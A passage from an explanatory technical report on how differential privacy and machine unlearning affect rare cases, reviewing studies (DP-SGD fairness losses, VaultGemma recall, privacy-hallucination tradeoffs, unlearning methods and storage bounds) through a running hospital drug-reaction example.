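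They found similar losses for darker-skinned faces, less common groups of animals and tweets in African-American English. The tweet experiment was somewhat artificial, because they made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets that revealed the right answer. Not all small classes suffered. Reptiles were relatively rare in the animal photographs, but the private model still recognized them well.

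Average accuracy can hide this kind of loss, as it did for a language model trained on Reddit posts. The private and ordinary versions both predicted the next word correctly about 18% of the time. But the private versions used a smaller vocabulary and did worse for people who wrote with a moderately wide range of words. Common words make up most correct predictions, so losing the rarer ones hardly changed the average.

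Xu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment at a similar privacy budget (ε ≈ 6.6). Accuracy fell from 99% to 92% on the digit 2 and from 93% to 25% on the digit 8. The original result went in the same direction, but its private network reached 77% on the digit 8. Both teams used the same 500 images and networks of the same size. One difference was the learning rate, which was 0.01 in the replication and 0.05 in the original. The privacy guarantee cannot account for a 52-point gap at nearly the same ε, so the details of training must explain most of it.

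### Groups that are large but hard to learn

Xu and colleagues then tried two census datasets, where the task was to predict income, and found no consistent harm to the smaller group:

| Dataset | Group | Records | Accuracy lost under DP-SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Men | 30,527 | 7.4 points |
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | Women | 14,695 | 2.8 points |
| Dutch (ε = 2.7) | Men | 30,273 | 15.3 points |
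| Dutch (ε = 2.7) | Women | 30,147 | 4.7 points |

Men lost more accuracy in both datasets, although they were half of one and the majority in the other. In every dataset the group that lost more also had larger gradients. A small group tends to have large gradients because the model learns it slowly, but a large group can have them too if its cases are complicated.

Their remedy gives each group its own cap, which is higher if many of the group's gradients exceed a common threshold. They report that this evens out the losses. The noise must match the highest cap, so groups with lower caps get stronger privacy than the stated ε. But the method requires each record's group to be known in advance. Nobody would have created a group for the woman's susceptibility before her reaction, and a higher cap does little for a group with only one record.

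Sanyal and colleagues found further evidence that a subpopulation's size does not fully explain how much accuracy it loses under private training. They divided a set of 160,000 celebrity photographs into small subpopulations using 11 attributes, such as hair colour, and trained networks to classify gender. Stricter privacy widened the gap between accuracy on the rare subpopulations and overall accuracy. With a different set of 11 attributes, the subpopulations had a similar range of sizes, but private training did not produce a large gap. A hospital therefore could not tell which rare conditions a private model would fail on just from the number of patients with each condition.

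### Private medical models

Studies disagree about how much private training of medical models harms smaller groups. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) reports that private models predicted patient deaths poorly. Deaths and many minority patients were in the tail of the data. Private training gave majority groups, such as white patients and patients who survived, the most influence over predictions for everyone. This could be dangerous even if a group's accuracy looked acceptable, because predictions for patients in that group would be based on data from people unlike them. The paper recommends that studies of privacy and fairness report such losses of influence alongside accuracy.

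Two studies of medical images were more encouraging. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) trained private models on 193,311 chest X-rays and on 1,625 abdominal scans, where the task was to detect a type of pancreatic cancer. It reports excellent diagnostic accuracy and fairness. Berrada and colleagues found that their private chest X-ray model had no larger gaps between groups than an ordinary one. They found the same with models trained from scratch on smaller datasets from earlier fairness studies. They suggest that the large gaps in earlier work came from inaccurate private models rather than from privacy itself.

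These findings conflict less than they seem to, since *Chasing Your Long Tails* found its unfair influence in models that had already lost much of their accuracy, while Berrada and colleagues found no extra unfairness in models that had kept theirs. X-rays may also suit private training better than patient histories, since thousands of images can share the same visual signs of a disease.

Such group comparisons can still miss failures on rare cases. If a group had 10,000 patients and the model missed all ten with an unusual form of a disease, the group's accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Pancreatic cancer is rare in the population, but it was one of the two answers the model had to learn, so it was not a singleton in that dataset.

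### Factual knowledge in VaultGemma

VaultGemma, the language model that Google trained privately with ε ≤ 2, allows a comparison between factual recall and other abilities. *VaultGemma* compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size. Three of the tests below are multiple-choice, so the last column subtracts the score that guessing would earn:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma's share of Gemma's score | Share after subtracting guesses |
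| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | 94% | 80% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 73% | 58% |
| Likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 64% | 39% |
| Trivia without answer options (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 28% | 28% |

The relative gap is widest for trivia, the test that depends most on specific facts. Correcting for guessing shrinks the difference between trivia and the other tests, so the tests' format explains part of it.

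The two models differ in more than privacy. VaultGemma uses the older design and training data of the Gemma 2 series, and it trained on shorter sequences. Lack of exposure to the facts is an unlikely explanation, though, because VaultGemma made about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. It trained for 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens.

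The DP limit also cannot explain most of the missing trivia. At ε = 2, the limit allows reliable recall of a fact that appears in just five sequences, even if the model would otherwise guess it only once in 10,000 attempts. Most trivia answers probably appear in far more than five sequences in 13 trillion tokens.

The model might learn even a fact from a single document despite the limit. The developers included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Seven copies could multiply the probability of a right answer by as much as e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

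### Do private models state more falsehoods?

A private model that fails to learn a fact may state something false instead. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models the title of a Wikipedia article and having them write the text. Another language model split the text into claims and checked each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims the article supports.

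They first fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science that editors had created after GPT-J's original training data ended:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
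| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 4.8 points, while private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it by only 0.9. At ε = 8, the model scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, although that difference could be chance. Both privacy budgets are loose, and at ε = 16 the guarantee allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by almost 9 million.

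The size of the effect depends on which language model does the judging. When a different model checked the science articles, the gap between ordinary training and ε = 8 shrank from 2.6 to 1.7 points, and it disappeared at one setting that made the generated text more random.

Human ratings agree with the main results. Five graduate students in computer science rated claims on 30 AI topics. For the 15 topics on which both models had scored well automatically, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims to be true, compared with 43% of the private model's (ε = 16). The share of claims supported by the source article fell from 54% to 32%. For the 15 low-scoring topics, the share of true claims was almost the same (18% and 17%), but the share supported by the source fell from 19% to 9%. The sample is small, but it suggests that the problem is not just an artifact of automatic scoring.

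The private models wrongly described AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, as a shooter video game. The ordinary model was also wrong, claiming that the system generates molecular structures. In a hospital, an invented drug interaction could do more harm than a missing one if a doctor acted on it.

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the extra errors partly to noise spreading a model's predictions over more words, which shifts some probability to false answers. They demonstrated this with a very simple model trained on 200 statements about people, foods and places. Of the 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. The more noise they added to the model's word counts, the more often it generated false statements.

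Flatter probabilities did not harm what GPT-J already knew. On articles from its original training data, private and ordinary fine-tuning gave nearly the same scores, between 29.5% and 30.6%. The private models were less certain on these articles too, but their ranking of likely words stayed closer to the ordinary model's. This supports the case for public pretraining, since the main problem with private fine-tuning was that it failed to add new facts, not that it erased old ones.

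VaultGemma was trained with privacy protection from the start, and its losses were larger. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored 49.4%. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 XL (39.1%), a 2019 model that cannot have been trained on them.

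The study did not train any model to express uncertainty, which might turn some of the false claims into admissions of ignorance.

### How often must a private model see a fact?

Ramesh and colleagues also controlled how often each fact appeared, from 1 to 60 times per pass through the training data. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

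Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions. At ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned nothing, even from facts that had appeared 900 times by the end of training. For the extremely loose budget of ε = 1,311, the paper gives the threshold as 30 repetitions in one place and 7 in another. The 7 comes from a direct comparison in which a GPT-2 without pretraining needed 30, so the other passage may confuse the two models.

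The DP limit permits far more recall than DP-SGD achieved. If GPT-2 initially gave the right answer a probability of one in a billion, the limit would permit a 50% chance of recall after two copies at ε = 13 or four at ε = 6, but DP-SGD failed with 60 copies.

The experiment was also an unusually hard test for DP-SGD. With five facts at each of six frequencies, one pass contained only 580 examples, and each batch had 64. At ε = 13, the noise left in the average gradient was about 9,000 times VaultGemma's. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how many repetitions a large private model would need. They do show that a hospital cannot fine-tune a language model on a few hundred records with DP-SGD and expect it to learn the facts in them.

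### How much of the loss does privacy require?

For cases with many similar records, the results fall far below what the DP limit permits:

| Case | Similar records | ε | Permitted by the limit | Achieved with DP-SGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit 8, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 500 | 6.2 | Almost 100% | 77% |
| Digit 8, Xu and colleagues | 500 | 6.6 | Almost 100% | 25% |
| Fictional facts, Ramesh and colleagues | 60 | 13 | Almost 100% | Below 50% |

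A simpler problem shows how much the method can matter. Suppose a hospital already knows which records describe the same kind of case, and the two possible labels, "warn" and "do not warn", are equally likely beforehand. A program counts the records with each label, takes the difference, adds random noise and outputs the label that comes out ahead. Adding or removing one record changes the difference by 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough for the guarantee. If all k records have the right label, the program is wrong with probability

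½ · e^(−kε)

which is exactly the smallest error that the DP limit allows. At ε = 0.1, it needs 24 records to bring the error below 5%.

Sanyal and colleagues describe a cruder program, which flips each label with a probability of 47.5% and then takes a majority vote. It gives the same guarantee, DP at ε = 0.1, but needs about 1,100 records to reach the same accuracy. The extra thousand or so records are therefore due entirely to the method.

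A neural network has a harder task than either program because it must also learn, privately, which records belong together. Sanyal and colleagues cite proofs that some learning problems require far more data with privacy than without it. Some of the shortfall in the table may therefore be unavoidable for reasons the simple limit does not capture. But the 52-point difference between the two MNIST experiments shows that much of it depends on how developers train the model.

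At ε = 1, a second patient with the woman's reaction raises the limit on the next patient's chance of a warning from 27% to 74%, and a third raises it to 96%. The additional patients would help much less under DP-SGD. With the settings described earlier for the hospital's 100,000 records, which give ε ≈ 1.26, three such records could push the model by at most 300 in total, against noise of 400.

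## What forgetting requests do to rare cases

In the EU, people can make forgetting requests under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent to its use. The exceptions include some for public health and scientific research. A hospital might rely on one of these to keep the record of a dangerous drug reaction, so the woman's request might not succeed.

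Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, say it is still an open question whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though researchers often assume it does. They add that erasing a whole model because one person asked would probably be too broad a reading of the law. On a related question, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining that data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case.

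The Board's legal test is whether anyone can recover personal data, while the technical test for unlearning is whether the record still affects the model at all. A rule that links two blood markers to a reaction might pass the legal test but fail the technical one. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, explain that the technical standard guards against a worst-case attacker who can recover both the unlearned model and all the remaining data. A hospital that keeps its records secure may not face such an attacker, so a weaker standard might let it keep the rule.

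In 2025, few developers met either standard by changing their models. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data-protection regulators. The experts agreed that unlearning was still mainly a research topic and that most developers used filters to block unwanted outputs instead.

### What a deletion costs other patients

Perfect unlearning removes exactly what the memorization score and influence measure. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* describes three possible outcomes, which the hospital's records can illustrate:

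| Deleted record | Memorization score | Influence on the next similar patient | Result of perfect unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 1,000 patients with a common allergy | About 0 | About 0 | Almost nothing changes |
| A record with a mistyped drug code | 0.85 | 0 | The model stops repeating the mistake |
| The woman with the antibiotic reaction | 0.85 | 0.60 | The next patient's chance of a warning falls from 0.70 to 0.10 |

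If the woman's reaction affects 1 in 100,000 patients, deleting her record raises the expected number of missed reactions per 100,000 patients from 0.3 to 0.9. Average accuracy falls by only 0.0006 percentage points. But if a missed reaction does 10,000 units of harm, as assumed earlier, the expected harm rises by 6,000 units, three times the harm from all the model's minor errors.

Most requests would harm other patients much less. In the ImageNet experiments, at most about a tenth of the memorized images strongly helped the model classify another image, so deleting a memorized record may often be like deleting the mistyped one. The hospital cannot easily tell which records would help other patients, because measuring a record's influence requires a similar case to test, and it has not yet seen another patient with the woman's susceptibility.

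The harm from deleting a record also depends on which other records have already been deleted. Suppose three patients had the reaction, and any one of their records is enough to give the next patient a 70% chance of a warning. Deleting the first two records leaves that chance unchanged, but deleting the third lowers it to 10%. If the hospital assessed each request separately, it would judge the first two harmless, even though they left the warning dependent on a single patient's record.

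### The cost of exact unlearning

Retraining without the record may be affordable for a model trained on 100,000 hospital records, but Bogen and colleagues say it is often too expensive for today's largest models. Developers could collect requests and honour them together at the next scheduled retraining. Gray and Smith report doubts about this, because developers may increasingly update existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

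An exact method that needs less computation divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. This design can miss rare cases. Suppose the hospital trains ten models and outputs a warning only if at least six of them do. Only one model has seen the woman's record. If that model warns the next patient with probability 0.70, the other nine do so with probability 0.10, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six warn is below 0.1%, even if nobody has requested a deletion.

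A developer can avoid this problem by training on general data first, saving a copy of the model, and then adding sensitive records. When someone asks for data to be deleted, the developer retrains from the saved copy. How much retraining this avoids depends on how well the developer predicted which data people would want deleted.

### Are memorized examples harder to unlearn?

Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead of retraining it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested several of them on forget sets with different levels of memorization. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one, using a "tug-of-war" score:

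score = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies on the forget set, the remaining training data or the test data. A perfect match scores 1. If the unlearned model's accuracy is 20 points too high on the forget set, 1 point off on the remaining data and 2 points off on the test data, it scores 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.78.

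The researchers computed memorization scores for the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made forget sets of 3,000 images each, using the images with the lowest scores, the highest scores or scores closest to 0.5. Most unlearning methods did worse on sets with higher memorization scores. For the least memorized images, leaving the model unchanged gave a good unlearning score, because a model retrained without them still classifies them correctly.

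Methods that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set showed the opposite pattern. They sharply lower accuracy on that set, which brings the model closer to a retrained one when the images are highly memorized. For images with low memorization scores, they lower it too far, since the retrained model would still classify them correctly.

Overshooting would be dangerous in the hospital. Retraining without the woman's record leaves the next patient with a 10% chance of a warning. Training the model to answer "do not warn" for the woman could lower that chance further and make the model confident in the wrong answer, whereas unlearning should only leave it ignorant of the reaction. If the model is confident, a system that refers only uncertain cases to a doctor would not refer the patient.

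Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning is harder when the network's internal features for the forget set are close to those for the remaining data. The network then mislabels even similar examples that nobody asked to delete.

Real requests would mix common and rare records, so the researchers combined 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorization and treated each group separately. On CIFAR-10, they did nothing for the first group, trained further on the remaining data for the second, and used SalUn, a wrong-label method that changes only the most relevant parameters, for the third. This combination scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for further training alone and 0.731 for SalUn alone. Splitting the forget set at random usually made results worse, so the gain came from sorting by memorization. An estimate based on the model's confidence takes less compute and worked about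 as well as the full memorization scores.

In a follow-up, Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet with forget sets of about 5% of the data. Their scores are percentages:

| Method | High memorization | Medium | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the error on the forget set while training on the rest (NegGrad) | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
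| Random labels | 74.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| SalUn | 45.0 | 71.8 | 95.0 |

Here the wrong-label methods also did worst on highly memorized images, so the exception Zhao and colleagues found does not always hold. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was less regular, and several methods did best on moderately memorized images.

The two studies' scores are not directly comparable. Tang and Khanna use signed differences instead of absolute ones, so that a model scores higher if it beats the retrained model on test data. But a model also scores higher if it is less accurate than the retrained model on the forget set. By that measure, lowering the woman's chance of a warning from 10% to zero would count as an improvement.

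One proposed method confines forgetting to a small part of the network and deliberately overfits that part to the forget set. It raised the ImageNet score for highly memorized images to about 87.

Unlearning difficulty can also be measured by damage to the rest of the model, and unusual examples may be easier to unlearn by that measure. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on ordinary sentence pairs and some random strings of characters. They then tried to remove sets of 512 examples by gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the model's error on those examples.

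The random strings took more steps to forget, and after one pass they were still more familiar to the model than unseen strings. But removing them hardly affected translation quality, while removing ordinary sentences quickly made the translations worse because the model also forgot similar sentences in its training data. Unlike the woman's record, a random string resembles no future case. Still, the result is another reason to leave the model unchanged when a patient with a common allergy asks for deletion, since the attempt could harm the model without removing anything specific to that patient.

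### Rare records in language models

Researchers usually test unlearning on randomly chosen examples, which seldom include rare ones. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses emails from the former energy company Enron to show what such tests can miss. The Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times in the emails, while the Pennsylvania code 484 appears once.

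Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and then tried to make it unlearn 100 of them. In the first version, the 100 emails were random. The second used the same emails with every area code changed to the rarest one, so any difference between the two results had to come from the code. The third used real emails with the least common codes. An attacker then tried to distinguish the forgotten emails from unseen ones, based on how well the model predicted them.

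The researchers measured leakage as the attack's relative gain in success compared with the same attack on a retrained model, so perfect unlearning scores zero:

| Method | Random emails | Same emails with the rarest code | Emails with uncommon codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB, which also trains on the remaining data | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
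| Langevin unlearning, which adds noise | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

Across the methods, attacks and datasets, leakage was at least 20% higher for rare records in most cases. Much of this gap existed before unlearning, because the original model had memorized rare records more strongly. In that model, emails with uncommon codes leaked 79% more than random ones. Gradient ascent removed 63% of the leakage for emails with uncommon codes and 53% for random emails, while SCRUB removed only 6% and 12%, respectively.

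Some results for the larger model, Llama-2 7B, showed the opposite pattern. Gradient ascent scored −0.562 on random emails and −0.464 on those with uncommon codes. Negative scores mean that the model assigned the forgotten emails lower probability than a retrained model would, which can also reveal that they were deleted. The experiment also tested small groups rather than singletons, since all 100 altered emails shared one code.

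Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and model quality. It uses DP-SGD for both the original training and the unlearning, so part of its advantage comes from the model having memorized less to begin with.

### Forgetting without the remaining data

Many approximate unlearning methods use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this forget-only unlearning is sometimes impossible unless the model stores more about its training data than ordinary learning requires.

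Their simplest example is a threshold learner. In a hospital version, the model stores the lowest dose at which any patient reacted to a drug and outputs a warning at that dose or above. Suppose the two lowest reaction doses are 40 and 45 mg in one dataset, and 40 and 90 mg in another. Both datasets produce the same model, with a threshold of 40 mg. If the patient who reacted at 40 mg asks for deletion, retraining would raise the threshold to 45 mg in the first case and 90 mg in the second. A forget-only program receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot produce the right threshold for each.

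The program could set a cautious threshold, such as 41 mg. That would protect future patients but also suggest that the deleted record was at 40 mg.

To handle the deletion correctly, the model has to store the second-lowest dose too, and to handle many deletions it has to store many doses. Radić and colleagues consider n records whose values come from N possibilities. For a suitable distribution of datasets, ordinary learning keeps log(N/n) bits about the data. Supporting up to m deletions, where m is at most n/2, requires at least

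m · [log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β)]

bits. Here β limits how often the program may output the wrong threshold, and h is the same yes/no uncertainty as in the bound for the next-symbol task. If N/n is 1,024, the ordinary model holds 10 bits. Supporting 100 deletions without error takes 1,000 bits, and allowing errors 5% of the time reduces this only to about 920.

These extra bits describe other patients, who have not asked to be forgotten, so making one person's data easy to remove requires the model to store more about everyone else. An organisation that deletes its training data to protect privacy may also find later requests harder to honour, because it can no longer retrain the model.

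The problem also affects learners that don't depend on one extreme record, such as ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose the model assigns one coefficient to each drug and records good outcomes as +1 and bad ones as −1. A drug's coefficient is zero whether it has one good and one bad outcome or three of each. If the penalty is 1 and a patient with a good outcome asks for deletion, the coefficient should become −1/2 in the first case and −1/6 in the second, but the correct value can't be determined from the zero alone. In a construction of this kind, Radić and colleagues show that the ordinary model holds no information about the dataset, while exact forgetting of single records requires about 0.2 bits of information per training example, or about 20,000 bits for 100,000 records.

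The bounds apply to guarantees that must hold for every dataset and every request. Radić and colleagues do not calculate them for large neural networks, which already memorize a lot. They leave open whether some of what these networks memorize could be used for unlearning.

A hospital that keeps its other records can store the extra information outside the model, but it still has to store it. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) notes that many methods with proven guarantees keep saved copies of the model, large collections of models or the entire remaining dataset.

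*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves lower limits on this storage. In its main task, a program must determine whether the records left after a deletion are consistent with some rule of a given type. For thresholds, that means checking whether some dose separates the patients who reacted from those who did not. If people only add records, the program needs to keep just two of them, the highest dose without a reaction and the lowest dose with one. If any group of people may ask for deletion, the program needs storage proportional to n, because its answers to different requests could together reveal the whole dataset.

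For other types of rule, the storage must be at least proportional to the smaller of n and the eluder dimension, which measures how many examples in a row can each add information to the earlier ones. This limit applies to any central storage, inside or outside the model, and depends only on the type of rule. The result of Radić and colleagues depends on the particular learner and also covers tasks such as regression.

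Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the storage. One gives each person a "ticket", a small piece of information to return with a deletion request. For thresholds, the tickets and the central storage need to grow only with the logarithm of n. The other limits the number of deletions. This can greatly reduce storage when few people ask for deletion, but for linear classifiers the storage grows exponentially with the number of deletions allowed.

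The hospital can keep this information more safely in an archive with restricted access than in a model that many people can query. It can also easily delete individual records from the archive, as with other external stores.

### Removing a record or removing an ability

The word "unlearning" also covers a different goal, removing everything a model knows about a subject. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* proposes keeping the word for this goal and calling the removal of particular examples' effects "untraining". Under these definitions, a privacy request calls for untraining. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make a chemical weapon is unlearning, because the forget set contains only some of the relevant examples and the removal has to generalize beyond them.

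Confusing the removal of a record's effect with the removal of an ability could be dangerous. If 20 other patients had the same reaction to the antibiotic as the woman, removing the effect of her record should leave the model's warning almost unchanged. But a method designed to remove an ability might treat her record as an example of "warning about this antibiotic" and erase what the model learned from all 21 patients.

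Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, make a similar point about federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. When one organisation left and the others retrained without its data, the new model misclassified only a small part of that data. Wei, Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove what was unique to the departing organisation, which is concentrated in rare cases, and keep what the others' data also support. Removing more would be unfair to organisations with similar data, because the model would get worse on their cases.

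If the woman is the only patient with the reaction, the two goals coincide. According to the paper on untraining, this always happens when the forget set contains every training example of a behaviour. An unlearning method, however precise, then can't remove the effect of her record without also removing the model's ability to warn of the reaction, unless other evidence supports the warning.

### Where privacy and forgetting agree and where they part

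If the hospital trained its model with differential privacy, it can satisfy the formal definition of unlearning for a single request, with the same ε and δ, by doing nothing. This guarantee is meaningful at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 it is loose enough that the model could keep a strong warning based on the woman's record, and she could reasonably object that nothing had changed.

The guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate. After 20 requests at ε = 1, the probability of an outcome could differ from that of a retrained model by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The hospital would have to retrain well before then. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) finds that, when developers rely on differential privacy alone, models with more parameters can absorb fewer deletions before losing too much accuracy. Under its assumptions, dedicated unlearning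 methods can avoid this.

Deletion requests and private training differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy on rare cases. In Feldman's Zipf example with ten labels, fitting all the singletons adds about 7 points of accuracy. If 1% of people ask for deletion, and their requests are unrelated to how rare their records are, the model loses about 0.07 points. Private training at ε = 1 loses at least 5.8 points, because it limits the chance of a right answer on each singleton to 27%. The gap would shrink if people with unusual medical histories were much more likely to ask for deletion. If half of the people whose records are singletons asked, the loss would be about 3.5 points.

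Forgetting on request therefore reduces safety less than private training does, but it protects only the people who ask, and only from then on. It can also expose them. Somebody who queried the hospital's model before and after the deletion would see the chance of a warning for the woman's details fall from 95% to 10%, and could infer that a record like hers had been removed. With private training at ε = 1, including or removing her record could change that chance by at most 17 points.

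The threshold example shows why a private model can forget easily without storing the extra bits. Its threshold cannot depend strongly on any one patient, so the model might use a noisy estimate of the dose above which dozens of patients have reacted. Deleting any one record would hardly change that estimate, but the model would also give no warning at 40 mg if only one patient had ever reacted to a dose that low.
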